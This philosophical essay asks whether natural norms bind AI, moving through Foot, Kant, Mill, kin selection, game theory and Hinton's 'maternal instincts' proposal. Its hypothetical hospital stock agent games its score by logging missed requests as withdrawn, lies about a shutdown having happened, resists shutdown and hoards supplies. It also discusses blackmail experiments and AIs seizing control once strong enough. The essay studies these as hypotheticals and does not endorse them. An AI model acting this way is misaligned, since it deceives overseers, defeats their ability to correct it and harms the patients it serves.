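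A clock's maker and owner usually want much the same thing from it, but with the stock agent, the company wants sales, the hospitals want supplies in their wards, and some managers may mainly want good figures. Suppose the agent learned in training to record missed requests as withdrawn, which improved its score. It is then malfunctioning by the standard of its designers' purpose, which was to keep patients supplied, but working properly by Wright's test, since it has this habit because of the effect on its score. A chatbot's flattery has a function in the same sense, though its developers consider it a fault.

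It is debatable whether training can give a system a proper function in Millikan's sense. Her first condition requires copies of earlier items. Training mostly adjusts a single model, but companies copy and build on the models that sell. Her second condition may also be met, because developers keep using a training method that has produced useful models, so each new model could get the function of being useful from that method. This doesn't settle whom the model should be useful to.

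So it makes little sense to say that a trained AI has a certain function without saying whose purpose or which history determines it. To decide whether to complain to the company, the engineers should look at what the company promised and what the hospitals bought. By that standard, the agent is faulty if it stays on after Friday, even if it runs the storerooms superbly. They should look at what its training rewarded to predict whether it will stay on.

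### A cuckoo, a dog, a cell and a copied brain

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its hosts' eggs out of the nest with its back. This behaviour is usual for cuckoos, has a selected function, and benefits the chick, which gets all the food. On Foot's account, a cuckoo that left the eggs alone would presumably be defective. The behaviour therefore meets four natural norms, even though it kills every other chick in the nest. It does not violate Aquinas's law either, because a cuckoo cannot understand a law. Conforming to nature in these senses does not make an animal safe for its neighbours, and it would not make a machine safe either.

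Dogs are a difficult case for Foot because people have bred them for human purposes. *John Hare's God's Command*, a discussion on the site Moral Apologetics, observes that she took her examples from wild animals, "the wolf and not the dog". Breeders gave bulldogs flat faces because buyers like them, and many bulldogs struggle to breathe. The flat face serves the function it was selected for but is bad for the dog. The theologian Jean Porter, quoted in The New Atlantis, similarly finds something perverse in cattle bred to be so muscular that they cannot walk. People shaped the stock agent for their own ends too, but it has no need comparable to the dog's need for air that those ends could violate.

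Now suppose chemists assemble a cell from bottled ingredients, and it feeds, repairs itself and divides. The first such cell has no ancestors, so its parts have no functions from a history of copying, only those the chemists intended. Yet it can starve, and starving is bad for it. After many generations its parts could acquire selected functions as well. It is harder to say whether the cell has a life form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to recognize something as an organism is already to assign it a life form, even if it is the first of its kind. But Thompson has also argued that an exact duplicate of himself, formed by lightning in a swamp, would have no life form, because nothing would connect it to one. On either view, the cell has needs of its own even though people made it.

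Finally, suppose a woman promises on Monday to feed her neighbour's cat, and on Tuesday engineers copy her brain into software. The copy remembers the promise. It may also report hunger, since it simulates circuits that evolved to make her eat, but it has no metabolism and will not starve. Whether Foot's norms still apply depends on whether the copy is human. If it isn't, the promise seems to stop binding it just because it has no neurons, which is hard to believe. Foot's defenders could say that the copy is continuing a human life and so keeps the human form. A Kantian would say that only its ability to reason matters. If the woman was reliable, the copy will probably try to get the cat fed, but only because the engineers copied her motives too.

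| Sense of "natural norm" | What grounds it | What it applies to | Does an AI fall under it? | Does that predict behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of nature | How the physical world works | Everything | Yes, but nothing can break it | Yes, though it seldom helps with questions about motives |
| What is usual in a species | How common a trait is | Members of a species or another population | Only by comparison with other AI systems | Yes, if the system resembles the rest |
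| Selected function | A history in which earlier versions lasted because of what they did | Parts, behaviours and products with such a history | Arguably, through training and copying | Partly: it suggests what the system will do in conditions like those of its training |
| Needs of a self-maintaining organism | The work an organism must do to stay alive | Organisms, whatever their origin | Not at present, but a machine that made its own parts could | Often, since organisms that ignore their needs seldom last |
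| Standards of a life form | How a kind of living thing characteristically lives | Living things | No, unless it is alive, and then its standards may differ from ours | Weakly, since many individuals fall short |
| Moral natural law | For Aquinas, a rational creature's share in God's government of the world | Rational creatures | Only if it can understand good and evil | No, since people often break it |

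## The argument that AI is outside nature and so not bound by its norms

Few of the norms that apply to wolves and bees apply to present AI systems, and some people find that alarming. They think living things belong to a natural order that restrains them, and they see AI as an intruder. Vladimír Havlík (2018), in *The naturalness of artificial intelligence from the evolutionary perspective*, asks whether AI is "unnatural, non-human and therefore dangerous to humanity", but defends a view in which the contrast between natural and artificial disappears. *Embracing The New Natural* describes and rejects a similar outlook in science fiction films, in which technology is our "unnatural counterpart" and AI will annihilate us.

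People tend to hint at the reasoning behind this fear without spelling it out, so the steps below are a reconstruction:

1. An AI is not part of nature.
2. Natural norms bind only what is part of nature.
3. Those norms are what keep creatures from destroying one another.
4. So nothing of the kind restrains an AI.
5. So we should expect an advanced AI to be hostile.

### Whether an AI is outside nature

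Whether AI is outside nature depends on what "nature" means. John Stuart Mill's *On Nature* (1874) gives the word two main senses, one of which covers everything that happens or could happen, together with its causes. A ship floats by the same laws as a tree that the wind has blown into the water, and a steam engine works because steam naturally expands. Mill thinks that people who make things only move objects into position and let natural forces do the rest. AI is part of nature in this sense, because the engineers who build a data centre add no new forces to the world and only arrange silicon and copper so that electricity runs the machines.

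Nothing can break the laws of nature, so someone who swallows poison conforms to them as fully as someone who eats lunch. Mill blames part of the confusion on the word "law", which can mean either a regularity or a command. He cites the French political thinker Montesquieu, who remarked that matter keeps its laws much more strictly than people keep theirs, as if both kinds of law were commands. People who fear that AI has escaped the laws of nature confuse the two meanings in the same way.

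In Mill's other sense, nature is only what happens without deliberate human action. An AI is outside nature in this sense, but so are bread, umbrellas and the hospitals that use the stock agent, so this is no reason to expect hostility from it. Deliberate human acts are also outside nature in this sense. If natural norms covered only what is natural in this way, they would not cover a planned murder, though they might cover an impulsive one. They would leave out most of the conduct that people want norms for.

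It is also unclear whether everything about an AI is outside nature in this sense. For example, human action led chatbots to flatter people, but nobody intended it. Havlík mentions a different test from Jan Romportl, which counts a thing as artificial if language fully determines what it is and natural if language cannot. A lift is artificial by this test, since its drawings and parts list contain everything that matters about it. A language model looks rather natural, because nobody can put billions of parameters into words. Havlík rejects the test because it depends on how much our language can describe, which changes.

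Aristotle, in the *Physics*, distinguishes natural things from artifacts by where their changes come from. A natural thing has a source of change and rest within itself, so an acorn grows into an oak on its own. A bed has no such source, and falls when dropped only because it is made of something heavy. Aristotle contrasts beds with people, who come from other people, and repeats Antiphon's remark that if you planted a bed and the rotting wood sprouted, it would produce wood and not another bed.

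A machine that changes itself does not automatically pass Aristotle's test. He compares such cases to a doctor who cures himself. The patient recovers through medical skill, which he has because he happens to be a doctor, not because he is a patient. The stock agent seems similar when it moves its work to another data centre, since it is good at renting servers and happens to need them itself. Robots that repaired themselves and built more robots of the same kind would come closer to being natural, since robots would then come from robots. Havlík warns against reading Aristotle's contrast between nature and art too sharply, because Aristotle also thought that art imitates nature.

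Present AI is probably artificial by Aristotle's standard, so this is the best case for the first premise. But his list of natural things includes fire and water as well as plants and animals. He thinks fire rises by nature, and fire can burn down a house. His examples of artefacts, a bed and a coat, are harmless. We can therefore infer very little about whether something is safe to live with from whether it has an inner source of change.

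The animated film *9* (2009) unintentionally illustrates the point. A scientist builds the intelligent machine that wipes out humanity, and later makes nine small dolls that each carry a piece of his soul. *Embracing The New Natural* observes that the film gives the dolls soft fabrics and simple mechanisms so that viewers see them as natural, while the machine is sharp and steely. But the scientist made both, so the difference between them lies in what he put into the dolls.

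### Norms that do not come from nature

The second premise is true of some norms, such as the standards for being a good wolf, which don't apply to a lift. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that an AI not bound by natural norms is under no norm that forbids it to harm people. Followers of Immanuel Kant deny this. Kant thought that a moral "ought" expresses a kind of necessity found nowhere else in nature, and that it holds for every rational being. If he was right, being outside nature would not exempt anyone from morality, because morality's authority does not come from nature.

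Deligiorgi defends this view against Foot, who derives moral norms from the human way of life. Deligiorgi says Kant could accept that some things are good for a living creature, but he would call this the wrong kind of goodness for morality, because whether an act serves an agent or its species is a different question from whether it is right. For example, a burglary may benefit the thief and his family but still be wrong.

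On the Kantian view, an AI does not need cells or a childhood to be bound by moral norms, but it does need certain abilities:

- It must act for reasons, which a thermostat does not.
- It must be able to assess its ends, and not only look for the best way of reaching them.
- It must be able to ask whether its reason could serve as a law for everyone, and to act on the answer.

Suppose the stock agent falsely tells the engineers that Friday's shutdown has gone through, in order to keep the wards supplied. If every agent sent false messages whenever they were useful, engineers would stop believing agents' messages and the trick would no longer work. The plan succeeds only because others are honest, so its principle could not be a law for everyone. A Kantian would say that an agent ought to tell the truth if it can understand this and can tell the truth for that reason.

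Present systems may not have these abilities. A language model can write out the reasoning in the last paragraph, but it has learned from many essays about Kant, and what it writes may have no effect on what it does next. The second ability is also in doubt. Lo Presti (2020), in *Ethical Consequences of Autonomous AI*, distinguishes systems that can choose only the means to a goal from systems that can also choose the goal. His example of a system that can choose its goal is Dolores, an android in the television series *Westworld*. Her makers cast her as a charming lady in a Western, but she decides to lead an uprising instead. The stock agent, as the hospitals use it, chooses only the means.

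Deligiorgi points out that no outward sign shows which beings are rational, and that people have wronged many whom they did not count as their own. She thinks reason should keep us from assuming we already know who belongs to the moral community. That is a good reason not to rule machines out in advance, but it does not show that any particular machine belongs.

Elizabeth Anscombe, an Oxford philosopher and a friend of Foot's, objected to Kant's idea that rational beings give themselves the moral law, since anyone who can make a law for herself can also break it. Deligiorgi replies that "giving oneself the law" is a metaphor, and that a person who wonders whether her reason could hold for everyone is acting more like a citizen than a monarch. But Deligiorgi also says that Kant explains only how the moral law depends on its ground, without supplying that ground. This offers little to persuade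 someone who doubts that there are any such rational requirements.

Thompson, who sides with Foot, accepts that some moral norms may not bind every species that can reason. So whether morality binds an advanced AI depends on an unsettled dispute about where norms come from, and the argument for hostility assumes that one side is right.

People create some norms by holding one another responsible, so these norms come from neither nature nor pure reason. Lo Presti describes a theory he calls normative rationalism, which treats this practice as the basis of human intelligence. If you commit yourself to a claim, you are also committed to whatever follows from it by your community's standards, even if you haven't noticed or don't like it. When the stock agent tells a ward that forty bags of saline are reserved for it, the agent is also committed to not having promised those bags to another ward.

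A speaker in this practice must keep track of some of its commitments. Lo Presti imagines someone who asserts that it is raining in Rio but doesn't accept that they need a reason to think so, such as being there or having heard a forecast. He says we could not count that person as believing it. The theory does not exclude non-humans in principle, and its supporters mention dolphins and Martians. In practice, though, others must also treat the speaker as answerable, and if a ward ran out of saline, its staff would probably complain to the hospital's managers or the company, not to the agent.

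### What natural creatures do to one another

Creatures do destroy one another, contrary to the third premise, which holds that natural norms keep them from doing so. Some wasps lay their eggs inside living caterpillars, and the larvae eat their hosts from within. Male lions kill cubs, and cuckoo chicks push their hosts' eggs out of the nest. Human beings are also part of nature, and they have wiped out whole species. Hunters killed off Steller's sea cow, a huge and placid relative of the manatee, within about thirty years of its discovery by European explorers in 1741, so any natural norms that bound them did not prevent the extinction.

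Mill observes that storms, diseases and famines regularly do to people "nearly all the things which men are hanged or imprisoned for". Many who admit this still feel that the course of nature should guide us. Mill replies that either we may kill and torture because natural events do, or we should stop asking what happens in nature and ask what it would be good to do. Anyone who imitates only the gentle parts of nature must already have some other standard for picking them out.

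A defender of the premise could answer that it concerns restraint within a group. Wolves in a pack mostly cooperate and don't treat one another as prey. Deer are as natural as wolves, but they aren't in the pack, so this restraint doesn't protect them. Likewise, an AI could be part of nature without sharing a group with people, and nobody could call it unnatural if it treated them as wolves treat deer.

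A wolf that could reason might no longer feel bound by a natural norm, even in a pack. McDowell imagines a wolf that knows how wolves get their food but wonders why it should join the hunt when it could idle and still take a share. He says that reason enables a creature to step back from its nature, and even obliges it to, so that the nature of its species no longer has unquestioned authority over what it does. He means this to apply to people. So if the ability to ask "why should I?" made a creature dangerous, it would make natural creatures dangerous too.

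The wolf may find a good answer. It might come to care about the others, or decide that it is unfair to take meat it did not help to catch. McDowell thinks people learn to see such reasons through their upbringing, which gives them what he calls a second nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Micah Lott defends Foot by arguing that human nature sets standards for how people should reason, not directly for how they should act. On this view, a wolf that reasons could ask its question, but it would be reasoning badly if its answer ignored what wolves need. On either view, what wolves normally do does not by itself settle what this wolf should do.

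In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume points out a similar gap in the moral writing of his time, where writers move suddenly from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how. The fact that wolves hunt together does not by itself imply that a particular wolf ought to. Foot and Thompson would say that a description of how wolves live already contains a standard, so no unjustified step is needed. But Hume's complaint also applies to the argument that AI is exempt from natural norms, because being made of silicon or designed by engineers does not by itself imply that a machine may do as it likes.

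### Being free of a norm and wanting to break it

Even if all three premises are true, and neither nature nor any other norm forbids an AI to harm people, it does not follow that the AI will be hostile. A monk's vow of silence does not bind his neighbour, but that gives us no reason to expect the neighbour to be shouting.

The argument seems to work because its fourth step says that nothing "restrains" an AI, which can mean either that nothing forbids it to act or that nothing holds it back in practice. A speed limit restrains drivers by forbidding them to go faster, while a speed bump restrains them by making it uncomfortable. Drivers often ignore a limit where there is no bump, and many would slow down for a bump even if there were no limit. The premises about norms cover what is forbidden, but predicting what an agent will do requires premises about what holds it back and what drives it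 forward, since a parked car will not hit anyone even on a road with no speed limit or bumps.

Foot's early comparison of morality with etiquette helps to separate whether a rule applies to you from whether it influences what you do. The rules of etiquette apply to you whether or not you care about them. If you ask your host what he earns, others can correctly call you rude even if you never wanted to be polite.

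Consider honesty in reporting how many of the wards' requests were filled:

| | Motivated to report honestly | Not motivated to report honestly |
|---|---|---|
| A norm of honesty binds it | A conscientious clerk | A clerk who fiddles the figures |
| No norm of honesty binds it | A program that cannot grasp moral reasons but that training has made reliably accurate | A similar program that reports whatever earns the best score |

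A manager who wants accurate figures should prefer the reliable program to the dishonest clerk, even though only the clerk can do wrong. Whether a norm of honesty binds an agent matters for other reasons. If it does, it makes sense to blame the agent for lying, and perhaps to reason with it about why it shouldn't. If not, the blame lies with the people who built or used it. If knowing what is right would move a sufficiently intelligent agent to do it, then being bound by the norm would also make such an agent safer. But that claim has serious problems, and even if it were true, it wouldn't imply that an agent not bound by the norm would be malicious.

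The premise that AI is outside nature also appears in arguments for the opposite conclusion. Havlík mentions the view that "artificial intelligence" is a contradiction in terms, because intelligence requires autonomy and all of an artefact's purposes come from its designers. If that were right, a machine could have no hostile purpose of its own. Havlík thinks the philosopher Daniel Dennett refuted this view by showing that a mind can be autonomous even though its purposes came from somewhere else. Even if the view were right, it would offer little protection, because a machine with no purposes of its own can still be dangerous, as a landmine is.

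Others think the difference between machines and people leaves the outcome open. The New Atlantis reports that the theorists of "Friendly AI", who study how to build machines that behave morally, think robots are just as likely to be benevolent as malevolent, and that even a malevolent robot would have reasons quite unlike ours. "Just as likely" is no better supported than a confident prediction of war, since not knowing a machine's motives does not make the chances even. But these theorists at least start from the machine's psychology. Nobody can infer a machine's motives from the label "unnatural" alone, because it fits Butler's calm machines, the murderous one in *9*, and machines with no motives at all.

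### The version about missing restraints

What makes the argument persuasive, perhaps, is a sound thought about psychology in the wrong vocabulary. People usually refrain from hurting each other for reasons that have little to do with which norms bind them. They feel sorry for the victim, or they would be ashamed, or they fear what would happen next. A machine might have none of these reactions. With norms left out, the argument would run like this:

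1. Most people refrain from seriously harming others, even when they would gain by it, partly because of psychological restraints such as sympathy and shame.
2. High intelligence does not guarantee that an agent has such restraints.
3. An advanced AI may therefore lack them, unless its training or design supplies something that does the same work.
4. An advanced AI will probably have goals that it could sometimes serve by harming people.
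5. So an AI that lacks such restraints, and that people cannot control, will probably harm people at some point.

This version does not mention or depend on nature. A ruthless person born in the usual way can lack the restraints, and an exact software copy of a kind woman's brain might keep them. It also supports a different conclusion, that the agent would cause harm rather than be hostile, since an agent without sympathy has no particular wish to hurt anyone. That conclusion holds only if nothing replaces the restraints and nobody can stop the agent.

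Evidence can bear on each step. The second is fairly secure if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is even roughly right. The fourth depends on the agent's goals and on what it would lose by doing harm, as the off-switch arithmetic showed. The third is the hardest to judge. Language models learn from writing that is full of sympathy and shame, and developers train them to refuse harmful requests. The blackmail experiments show that whatever restraint those models had could fail in a situation researchers had built to tempt them, but they do not show that the models had none.

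Mill's essay is partly reassuring about the third step. He argues that nearly every admirable human trait is a victory over instinct. He says that fear is natural and courage takes training, that children need long training to learn self-control, and that the sense of justice is entirely artificial. Some of his evidence is worthless, such as his claim that "savages are always liars", but the way small children divide a cake illustrates his point about justice. If human restraints come largely from training, being artificial does not prevent an AI from having them.

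But Mill holds that goodness can be cultivated only because sympathy is natural in people, along with selfishness. An AI's developers may have nothing comparable to build on, or only what the model has picked up from human writing. Mill also warns that uncultivated sympathy tends to stop at a small circle, so that people can be delightful to those they care about and "grossly unjust and unfeeling to the rest of the world". The stock agent that filled its own storerooms with saline while another hospital postponed operations behaved in much the same way, without needing to feel anything for anyone.

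## Reciprocity, shared vulnerability and the restraints of social animals

An AI without sympathy or shame might still come to terms with people, as strangers and even enemies often do with each other. Three bioethicists, David Lawrence, César Palacios-González and John Harris, doubt that we can count on this. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Shylock Syndrome* (Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics, 2016), they argue that people's reasons for respecting one another depend partly on a shared nature, which an artificial person might not have. (Harris has long used "person" for any being that can value its own existence, whatever it is made of.)

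### What Shylock shares with his enemies

Shylock is the Jewish moneylender in Shakespeare's *The Merchant of Venice*, whom the city's Christians insult and spit on. "If you prick us, do we not bleed?" he asks. He wants them to see that what hurts them also hurts him. In outline, Lawrence and his colleagues reason from his speech to AI like this:

1. People have moral and prudential reasons to respect one another, and we would expect the same reasons to hold between us and intelligent creatures from another planet.
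2. To act on those reasons, each side has to know what harms the other.
3. Among people, that knowledge comes largely from being vulnerable in the same ways.
4. An artificial person might have a radically different nature.
5. If the two sides also competed for resources, they might be unable to live together in peace.

The Golden Rule is to treat others as you would want to be treated, which is good guidance only if they want roughly what you want. The hospitals' stock agent loses nothing when someone pauses it overnight. If it treated a ward as it would be content to be treated, it might leave the ward without saline until morning. People likewise might not know whether deleting one of an artificial person's copies, restarting it or editing its goals would harm it.

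Both sides would also need energy, materials and space, and machines that multiply, like the self-copying robotic blocks the paper cites, would need more of all three. Without a common sense of what counts as harm, the two sides would struggle to agree on how to share. But Lawrence and his colleagues say only that artificial persons *might* differ from us radically and that peaceful coexistence in the same territory *could* be impossible. They are questioning the assumption that such beings would treat us as creatures that matter, not forecasting a war.

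The step about knowledge looks weaker now than it did in 2016. A language model has never been thirsty, but it can explain what happens to a patient without fluids better than most of her visitors could. Shared needs can also make competition worse. Two villages fight over a well because both need water. A machine that needs no food does not compete with people for it, though data centres do compete with them for electricity and land.

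Shared vulnerability also did little to protect Shylock. The Venetians who spat on him knew that he bled. He ends his speech by asking whether he should not take revenge when they wrong him, and he goes on to demand a pound of flesh from the merchant Antonio. Knowing from your own case what hurts someone can help you hurt him as well as spare him. So a common nature cannot be the only thing that restrains people.

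### Helping relatives

One evolved source of restraint is kinship. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping others can spread even though helping is costly. *Hamilton's rule* says that it spreads when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the one it helps, both measured in offspring, and *r* is their relatedness. For full siblings *r* is ½, and for first cousins it is ⅛. Suppose a bird's alarm call costs the caller one chick on average and saves three. If the chicks belong to its sister, *rb* is 1.5 and the habit of calling spreads. If they belong to a cousin, *rb* is 0.375 and the habit dies out. With relatedness zero, *rb* is zero however great the benefit, so it never exceeds a positive cost.

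In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks applies this to people and machines. He observes that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. (He prints the condition backwards, with the ratio of cost to benefit greater than relatedness, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) He expects kin selection to make AIs favour one another instead. Two identical copies of the stock agent have a relatedness of 1, so selection would favour any sacrifice by one copy that helped the other more than it harmed the first.

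Hendrycks thinks group selection would not help people either. Groups whose members help one another may outcompete less cooperative groups, but a group of AIs would benefit from including people only if people contributed something. Chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop but attack neighbouring troops without mercy.

However, Hamilton's rule covers only one way that helping can spread. Shepherds breed large dogs to guard sheep and raise the puppies among lambs, and many of these dogs will face a wolf to protect the flock. The dogs gain nothing through kinship with the sheep, but guarding spreads because shepherds keep and breed the good guards. Since the relatedness between machines and people is zero, we should not expect care for people to evolve in machines through kinship, but developers can still select for it.

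### Why retaliation needs rough equality

Unrelated animals can also help each other if they meet repeatedly. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for a hungry member of their group, which may return the favour another night. The standard model of this is the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two hospitals can each share or hoard saline whenever there is a shortage. If both share, each gets 3 points. If both hoard, each gets 1. If one hoards while the other shares, the hoarder gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each hospital scores higher by hoarding, whatever the other does, so two self-interested hospitals end up with 1 point each.

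Now suppose that shortages keep happening, and that each hospital will share until the other hoards, then hoard for ever. Let δ be how much the next round counts compared with this one, which depends on how patient a hospital is and how likely the two are to meet again. Sharing for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which is 3/(1 − δ). Hoarding now is worth 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ ½. The threat of permanent retaliation therefore keeps both hospitals sharing if the next round counts at least half as much as this one.

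The result changes if one side becomes strong enough to take what it wants. If betrayal gives it 5 now and 4 in every later round, while sharing gives it 3 each round, it will betray however much weight it puts on the future. In general, if betrayal leaves the stronger side with *v* in each later round, it will share only when δ ≥ 2/(5 − *v*).

| Stronger side's payoff in each round after a betrayal | How much the next round must count for it to keep sharing |
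|---|---|
| 1 | at least 0.50 |
| 2 | at least 0.67 |
| 2.5 | at least 0.80 |
| 3 or more | no weight below 1 is enough |

So a growing advantage erodes cooperation before it makes one side invincible, but doubt about who would win helps the weaker side. Suppose δ is 0.9 and an attempt to seize control yields 4 in every later round if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. The stronger side should then keep sharing unless it thinks its chance of success is above about 59%.

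Hendrycks also expects reciprocity to restrain AIs only as long as people can do something for them. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, because ravens have little to offer. Very capable AIs might trade favours and build reputations among themselves while people, he writes, end up "left out in the cold".

### Hobbes and Hume on the weak

Thomas Hobbes built his political theory on the equality that this model needs. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people are roughly equal in the respect that matters most, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has reason to fear everyone else, and so to accept a common power that keeps the peace. Hobbes thought God, by contrast, has the right to rule because nobody can resist him, not because people owe him gratitude for creating them. An AI that nobody could resist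 would have no reason to fear people or to accept a common power with them, and unlike God, it would not have created them.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concluded that people would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, because justice consists of rules that are useful between parties who can trouble one another. He thought this was already people's situation with animals. He added that Europeans' superiority over the peoples of the Americas had tempted them to imagine they were in the same situation there, and to abandon all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

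Compared with a much more powerful AI, people would be like the weak creatures in Hume's example. But he also thought "the laws of humanity" would bind the strong to treat such creatures gently. Humanity here means compassion, which does not depend on what the weak can do in return.

Compassion could change the outcome of the game. The payoffs so far assume that each side cares only about its own share. Suppose instead that the stronger side values each unit the other gets at half a unit of its own, and that after a betrayal it would seize 4 in each later round and leave the other with nothing. Sharing is now worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 to it in each round. Betrayal still brings 5 at first but only 4 afterwards, so it will share if 4.5 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 4δ, which means δ ≥ ½, the same condition that held between equals. If it valued the other's units at more than two-thirds of its own, it would share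 even in a single round with no prospect of retaliation.

### Restraint between unequals

Most people could not defend themselves against the strongest person in their street, but they rarely have to, because the police and courts would intervene. In the game, if a court reduced what the stronger side kept after a betrayal from 4 to 2, that side would share again whenever the next round counted at least two-thirds as much as this one. But the court must be able to overpower the stronger side, and it must want to protect the weaker one. Antonio is helpless when Shylock comes for his pound of flesh, and a Venetian court saves him. The same court then strips Shylock of his wealth and requires him to become a Christian. Shylock shares the Venetians' vulnerability, but that does not give him equal standing in their court.

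People now run the courts and the data centres, but if AIs became too capable for people to police, other AIs might have to do it. Hendrycks considers this more promising than relying on reciprocity or kinship to restrain AIs. Among some social animals, members of a group band together against anyone who tries to exploit them, and he suggests that cooperative AIs could do the same. They would also need a reason to act on people's behalf. One possible reason is that an AI that is strong today may be weak compared with its successors, so it could have an interest in rules that protect the weak in general. But it might prefer rules that protect only weak AIs.

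Mutual dependence works differently, by making betrayal harmful to the betrayer. An AI that needs technicians to replace its failed processors loses their help if it drives people away. As with Butler's machines, this protects people only while the AI needs them.

People can care for those who can neither repay them nor retaliate. Parents get up at night for their infants, and some people leave their money to donkey sanctuaries. The philosopher Peter Singer has described how people have gradually widened the circle of those whose interests they consider, from family and tribe to other nations and races. But human care is inconsistent, which makes it an imperfect precedent for AI. Someone may pay for her cat's operation and eat a battery-farmed chicken for dinner. The two animals are equally powerless against her, and she treats them differently because she feels differently about them.

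Training can also produce restraint that neither kinship nor retaliation would, as it does in dogs that guard sheep. But it can go wrong. Hendrycks describes a dog in Paris that was given a steak in 1908 for saving a child from drowning in the Seine. The dog kept saving children and getting steaks until people realized it was pushing the children in. They had wanted a dog that cared about drowning children but had rewarded it for pulling children out of the river. Developers who reward an AI for comforting people could similarly end up with one that prefers people to be upset.

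### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers want to give machines the vulnerability that Shylock appealed to. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) start from *homeostasis*, a living body's regulation of its temperature, chemistry and so on within the limits it needs to survive. They regard feelings as the mind's reports on how well this is going. Existing robots don't need feelings, because people keep them in working order. Man and Damasio therefore propose robots made of soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin as a threat and try to repair the damage. They hope that such a robot would care about what it does and cope better with situations nobody had planned for.

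USC Dornsife, part of the university where they did this work, gives a moral reason for the project. It compares AI agents to sociopaths, who feel little or nothing for others' pain, and adds that human sociopaths at least fear what could happen to themselves. This suggests that a vulnerable machine could be deterred, since a threat works only on someone with something to lose. But people must also be able to carry out the threat, so deterrence would weaken as the machine grew stronger.

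Vulnerability doesn't make a creature kind either, as the caterpillar-eating wasp larvae show. Man and Damasio accept this. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports that they think a highly intelligent robot with feelings would be safe if it also had empathy, and that they suggest two rules for robots: feel good, and feel empathy. They want an "obligatory link" between the robot's feelings and those of others.

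Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tried out such a link in simulations. In the simplest one, an agent with access to food can eat at each step or pass food to a partner who has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends. Yoshida and Man used reinforcement learning to train the first agent under different conditions:

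- When it aimed only to keep its own energy up, it rarely passed any food.
- When it could also see the partner's energy level, it still did not learn to help.
- When half of the partner's distress was added to its own, it shared food and kept both of them going.
- When it had both the sight of the partner's state and a share in the distress, it was more likely to pass food at the moments when the partner was low.

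The same pattern appeared when the agents had to move about and carry the food. Unsurprisingly, an agent feeds its partner when the partner's hunger counts against the agent. The negative results are more informative. Without that link, the agents did not help, even though they were vulnerable themselves and some could see that another was too.

In a further experiment, the agent could not see its partner's energy and had to infer it from an outward display, like a facial expression. It learned how its own displays matched its own energy, then read the partner's displays in the same way. This worked because Yoshida and Man had given both agents the same way of expressing their state. The result supports Lawrence and his colleagues on one point, that you can learn what hurts others from your own case only if they are built like you. A robot that learned about distress from its own battery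 and soft skin might be a poor judge of grief, though it could still learn about grief from books.

Vulnerability of this kind would come with self-preservation, because Man and Damasio want their machines to have a "meta-goal of self-preservation". A stock agent built to care about its own survival would have a reason to resist Friday's shutdown even if someone else had already placed the weekend's orders. Its designers would have given it the animal drive that Zador and LeCun expect machines to lack.

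Whether it did resist would depend on how strong the link was. Let *w* be the weight it gives to other people's good compared with its own. It accepts a shutdown when

*w* × (benefit to others) > (loss to itself).

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, though *w* governs what an agent chooses and *r* governs which genes spread. Suppose a shutdown would do the agent 10 units of harm by its own reckoning and spare patients 12. With the weight of one half that Yoshida and Man used, the harm to patients counts as 6, so the agent resists. It gives way only if *w* is above 10/12, or about 0.83. Between people and machines *r* is zero, but developers could in principle set *w* as high as they liked, if they knew how to build such a weight into a real system and make it cover the right people.

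### Hinton's mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in Toronto in 2026 that we need to make AIs "care more about us than they do about themselves" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*). He expects AIs to acquire a survival drive on their own, so he does not propose to give them one. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports his claim that any smart agent will soon have two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Hinton proposes building in "maternal instincts" because a mother and her baby are the only case he knows in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He prefers this to treating AI as an assistant because, as TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him, "you can't fire your mother".

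A mother can ignore her baby's crying without fear of retaliation, so the comparison fits Hume's case of the powerless creature well. The baby is less clearly in control, because although its crying may determine when the mother gets up, she decides where they live and what the baby is fed.

Harrison Dupré doubts that there is a maternal instinct to copy in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*. Many women do not feel an immediate bond with their babies, and research suggests that attachment often develops over time. She cites the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men constructed the idea of a ready-made instinct and called it science. This is a fair objection to the word "instinct", but it does not rule out Hinton's proposal. If parents largely learn to care, a machine might learn to care too. But learned care can fade, so Hinton has less reason to expect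 that the machine's care would last.

Maternal care is also a central case of Hamilton's rule, with relatedness (*r*) of ½, and it evolved to benefit a mother's own offspring. A lioness feeds her cubs the young of other animals. If the stock agent came to love its own hospitals' patients as a mother loves her children, it might strip the region of saline even more ruthlessly. Parents are therefore a poor model for the machines Hinton needs, which would have to care about everyone.

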